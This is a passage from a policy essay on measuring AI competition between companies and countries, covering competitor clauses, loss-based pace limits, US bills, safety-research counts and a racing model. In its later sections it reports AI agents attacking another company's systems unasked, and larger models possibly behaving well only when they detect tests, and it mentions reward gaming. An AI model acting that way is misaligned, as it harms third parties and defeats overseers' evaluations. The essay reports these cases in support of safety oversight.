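The appendix also doesn't define "soon" or "significant" in months, and Anthropic itself decides whether it still has a lead. A company that wants to release a model benefits from concluding that a rival is close. The second clause is even harder to trigger because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and one secretive competitor is enough to prevent that.

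Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. When it justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other companies' models already pose, it must publish a comparison with competitors and get approval from both its board and an independent trust. This is better than leaving the judgement to the chief executive, but neither body has independent access to other companies' laboratories.

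The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI first confirmed that the risk had changed and announced the decision publicly. A release is easier to check than a belief about what a rival will soon build, because outsiders can test the released system.

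Companies are least willing to publish the information that would settle such questions. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, spent part of October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

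One solution would be for an evaluator with access to several companies to give a short answer, such as "company A is at least four months ahead" or "the companies are too close to rank", without releasing the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the access has fallen short of what the companies promised, partly because they want to protect their secrets. The companies would also have to let the evaluator compare them, and the comparison would still leave out Chinese companies. Even so, the evaluator's answer would be a far better basis for a competitor clause than public test scores.

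### Limits on the pace of progress

A limit on how fast models may improve requires a different kind of measure, one that shows how much each company's models have improved since last year on a scale that is comparable across companies. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it to do tasks. Each company would promise not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

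Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own losses and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it ignores the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on an index of general ability that Anthropic uses:

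| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also worries that companies would manipulate the measure, or shift their effort to the second stage of training, where badly designed rewards can train models to optimize for scores. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that losses are hard to compare between companies because they use different training data and split text into different fragments.

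Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, and auditors inside the company. He also suggests that companies wait before using a new model to build the next one. The combination is harder to cheat than a single number, but someone still has to decide what to do when the checks disagree, as a panel does when indicators conflict.

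A limit based on computing power would be simpler, but it could miss some of the best models. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is the threshold California's law on advanced AI uses to define a frontier model.

Members of Congress have proposed giving such powers to the government. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills, none of which is law:

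| Bill | Who tests the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, blocked releases, and limits on the growth of abilities or of the inputs to development |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

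An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

A regulator deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs tests of that model, and the developer's nationality or rank is irrelevant. Limiting the growth of abilities, as the SAFE AI Act would allow, requires a scale that stays fixed for years. The well-known indexes don't meet that requirement because their publishers keep revising them. A company that had reached its legal limit could fall back under it when a new version of the index came out, even if its model hadn't changed.

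A regulator might reasonably use the lag with China to decide how strict the limit should be. This would put CAISI in an awkward position, because it already measures the lag and the SAFE AI Act would give it the power to set limits. In 2025 the Commerce Department instructed CAISI to assess the abilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition in AI. The last of these comes close to a mandate to measure national standing. But an agency would benefit from finding a long lag if it wanted to justify a strict limit, or a short one if it were under pressure from American companies. Estimates of the lag should therefore come from more than one source, including one outside the American government.

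Timing is also a problem. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If any of the current estimates of the lag is right, people could download models better than today's best well before then.

### Finding where safety research is done

A government may want to know where safety research happens so that it can fund neglected subjects or find foreign partners. The most prominent count appears to show that China has taken over the field in a single year. Stanford HAI counted papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences:

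| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All responsible-AI papers | 1,278 | 1,521 |
| United States | 788 (62%) | 394 (26%) |
| China | 322 (25%) | 812 (53%) |

The next largest contributors in 2025 were Singapore with 112 papers, Britain with 103 and Hong Kong with 98. The counts for the top ten add up to 1,811, more than the total number of papers, so they must use full counting.

The American share fell by 36 percentage points, about 20 times the standard error, so chance can't explain it. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's overall lead in AI publications. However, China already had that lead in 2024, when the United States was far ahead in this count. A real change of this size would require American output to fall by half in a year when the field grew by 19%. By comparison, the American share of NeurIPS authors fell by about four points a year. The American figure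 for 2024 is exactly twice the 2025 figure, which may be a coincidence but is a good reason to check for double counting. Until someone explains the change, the figures are too unreliable to use for funding decisions.

Even correct figures would say little about research on controlling powerful AI. Stanford HAI's idea of responsible AI has 14 parts, among them privacy, fairness, environmental sustainability and the accuracy of answers. It finds papers by keyword and sorts them into four subjects:

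| Subject | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | 641 |
| Fairness and bias | 462 |
| Transparency and explainability | 405 |
| Privacy and data governance | 248 |

Some papers belong to more than one subject. The national totals cover all four subjects, so a country could rank first by publishing a lot on privacy. "Security and safety" is also broad and could include both protecting a school's data from hackers and preventing a model from deceiving its developers.

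The six conferences also leave out much of the work that matters for oversight. METR published its study of Anthropic on its own website, and Kaplan published his article on Anthropic's site. Many safety researchers work for American or British organizations that also publish on their own websites, so a conference count probably understates both countries' standing.

A virtual congress would avoid some of these problems, because specialists can name people whose work never appeared at a conference. The organizers could also survey a large share of a small field. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 established researchers work on the control of advanced AI and 150 of them answer. If those 150 are a random sample, the sampling error is about 30% smaller than for a random sample of 150 from a very large field.

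But a small field worsens the method's other weaknesses. If a few companies employ many of the researchers, respondents will often name their own colleagues, and it will be easy to guess who named whom. Chinese researchers whom Americans have never met could be missing from the results. Researchers also disagree about what safety research is, so a poll about "safety" might mainly measure those disagreements.

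The organizers could reduce these problems by asking about narrow topics, such as detecting deception or testing for hacking ability. They should bar respondents from naming anyone at their own employer and require a specific piece of work for every name. With these rules, a virtual congress would probably show where the leading people are better than any existing count does. But it would be a poor way to rank countries, since one laboratory's move to another city could change the order.

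### Leading countries can have unsafe systems

A country's standing in research doesn't show whether its AI systems are safe. In the most alarming known incident of 2026, agents from OpenAI, a leading company in the leading country, attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another technology company, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei reports similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

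More capable models may be somewhat safer in some respects. Kaplan's article, as IT之家 describes it, includes automated misalignment scores for four recent Claude models, which fall from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). But Kaplan cautions that larger models are also better at detecting tests, so they may behave better only during tests. The comparison covers four models from one company, so it can't support any conclusion about countries.

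The remedy is to measure safety separately, by testing how models behave under attack and inspecting how companies monitor them. This is difficult partly because little safety data is published. Stanford HAI finds that almost all leading developers publish results on tests of ability, while results on tests of responsible AI remain sparse. Until that changes, officials will know much more about how capable each country's models are than about how safe they are, and may treat capability as a sign of safety.

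### Can rankings feed a race?

The American "missile gap" is the classic warning about overestimating a rival. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, some American estimates projected that it would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 campaign for president. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s, partly because the scare had made it easier to win support for a large programme.

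Politicians can use almost any AI ranking to argue that their country must catch up or stay ahead. President Trump argued for staying ahead in September 2026, when he opposed calls to slow down on the grounds that the United States must not lose its lead. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". ChinaTalk and Parrack argue that the same lead allows the country to slow down. Better figures won't settle this disagreement, which is mostly about how a country should use its lead.

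There is also a theoretical argument that accurate information can do harm. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build a very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, which the model draws at random, and chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down:

team's score = ability − precaution

The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals that team's level of precaution. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The hostility between the teams, *e*, ranges from 0 (they don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster).

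Suppose there are two teams that know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by *d* and takes precautions *s*. The follower can win by cutting its own precautions to just below *s* − *d*, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile if

*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > *d* ÷ *e*

The leader therefore can't take precautions above *d* ÷ *e* without losing the race. With a lead of 0.3 and full hostility, it chooses a precaution level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the hostility lets it choose a level of 0.6.

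When teams don't know where they stand, cutting a precaution raises the chance of winning only slightly, so they cut less. A team that knows it is just behind can turn a certain loss into a certain win with one small cut, and the leader has to respond. Solving the model for two fully hostile teams gives these average chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Abilities range from 0 to 2 | Abilities range from 0 to 1 |
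|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own ability | 0% | 50% |
| Its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Both teams' abilities | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the risk in both columns, but most or all of the increase comes from teams learning their own ability, which real companies already know fairly well. A published assessment mainly gives them information about their rivals. This step, from the second row to the third, adds nine points in one column and nothing in the other. The model is therefore a weaker argument against publishing assessments than its general conclusion suggests.

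It also makes strict assumptions: there is one race with one winner, nobody can copy the leader, the teams can't make agreements or answer to a regulator, and precautions only slow a team down. But Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. If precautions prevent some of those setbacks, a careful team could be faster than a careless one.

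The model's most important omission may be agreements, because companies can't agree on a common limit without knowing something about one another. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Anthropic published its own losses less than two weeks later. The model implies that both disclosures made the race more dangerous, but they may have made a common limit possible. Neither company has agreed to one yet.

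### Correcting fears and sharing facts

Better measurement also ended fears of a missile gap, since satellite photographs were among the main reasons for the lower estimate. Likewise, an official who followed the model lag had no reason to panic over Kimi K3 in July 2026. But measurement calms people only if their fear is exaggerated, and an accurate assessment will intensify the race if a rival really is catching up.

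How assessors publish the results can still affect how officials respond. "The US leads in hacking by roughly four to seven months" helps an official decide what to prepare for, while "China is second" mostly encourages a campaign to be first. Assessors could also give regulators the details about unreleased models and publish only the estimated range of the lead.

Panels with members from rival countries might help more, since each side could correct the other's mistakes before publication, as the Japanese hosts of the JTEC panels could. A joint American and Chinese panel could begin with safety research that both sides have already published and a shared definition of a dangerous ability. Either government would find it harder to exaggerate the other's progress if its own experts had signed the findings.

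Such a panel would have official contacts to build on. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is useful only if both sides agree on what counts as an incident, so that would be a good first question for a joint panel. The panel couldn't check what either country's companies keep secret, and its members might not be free to disagree with their own governments. It should therefore publish its disagreements and the claims it couldn't check alongside its agreed findings.
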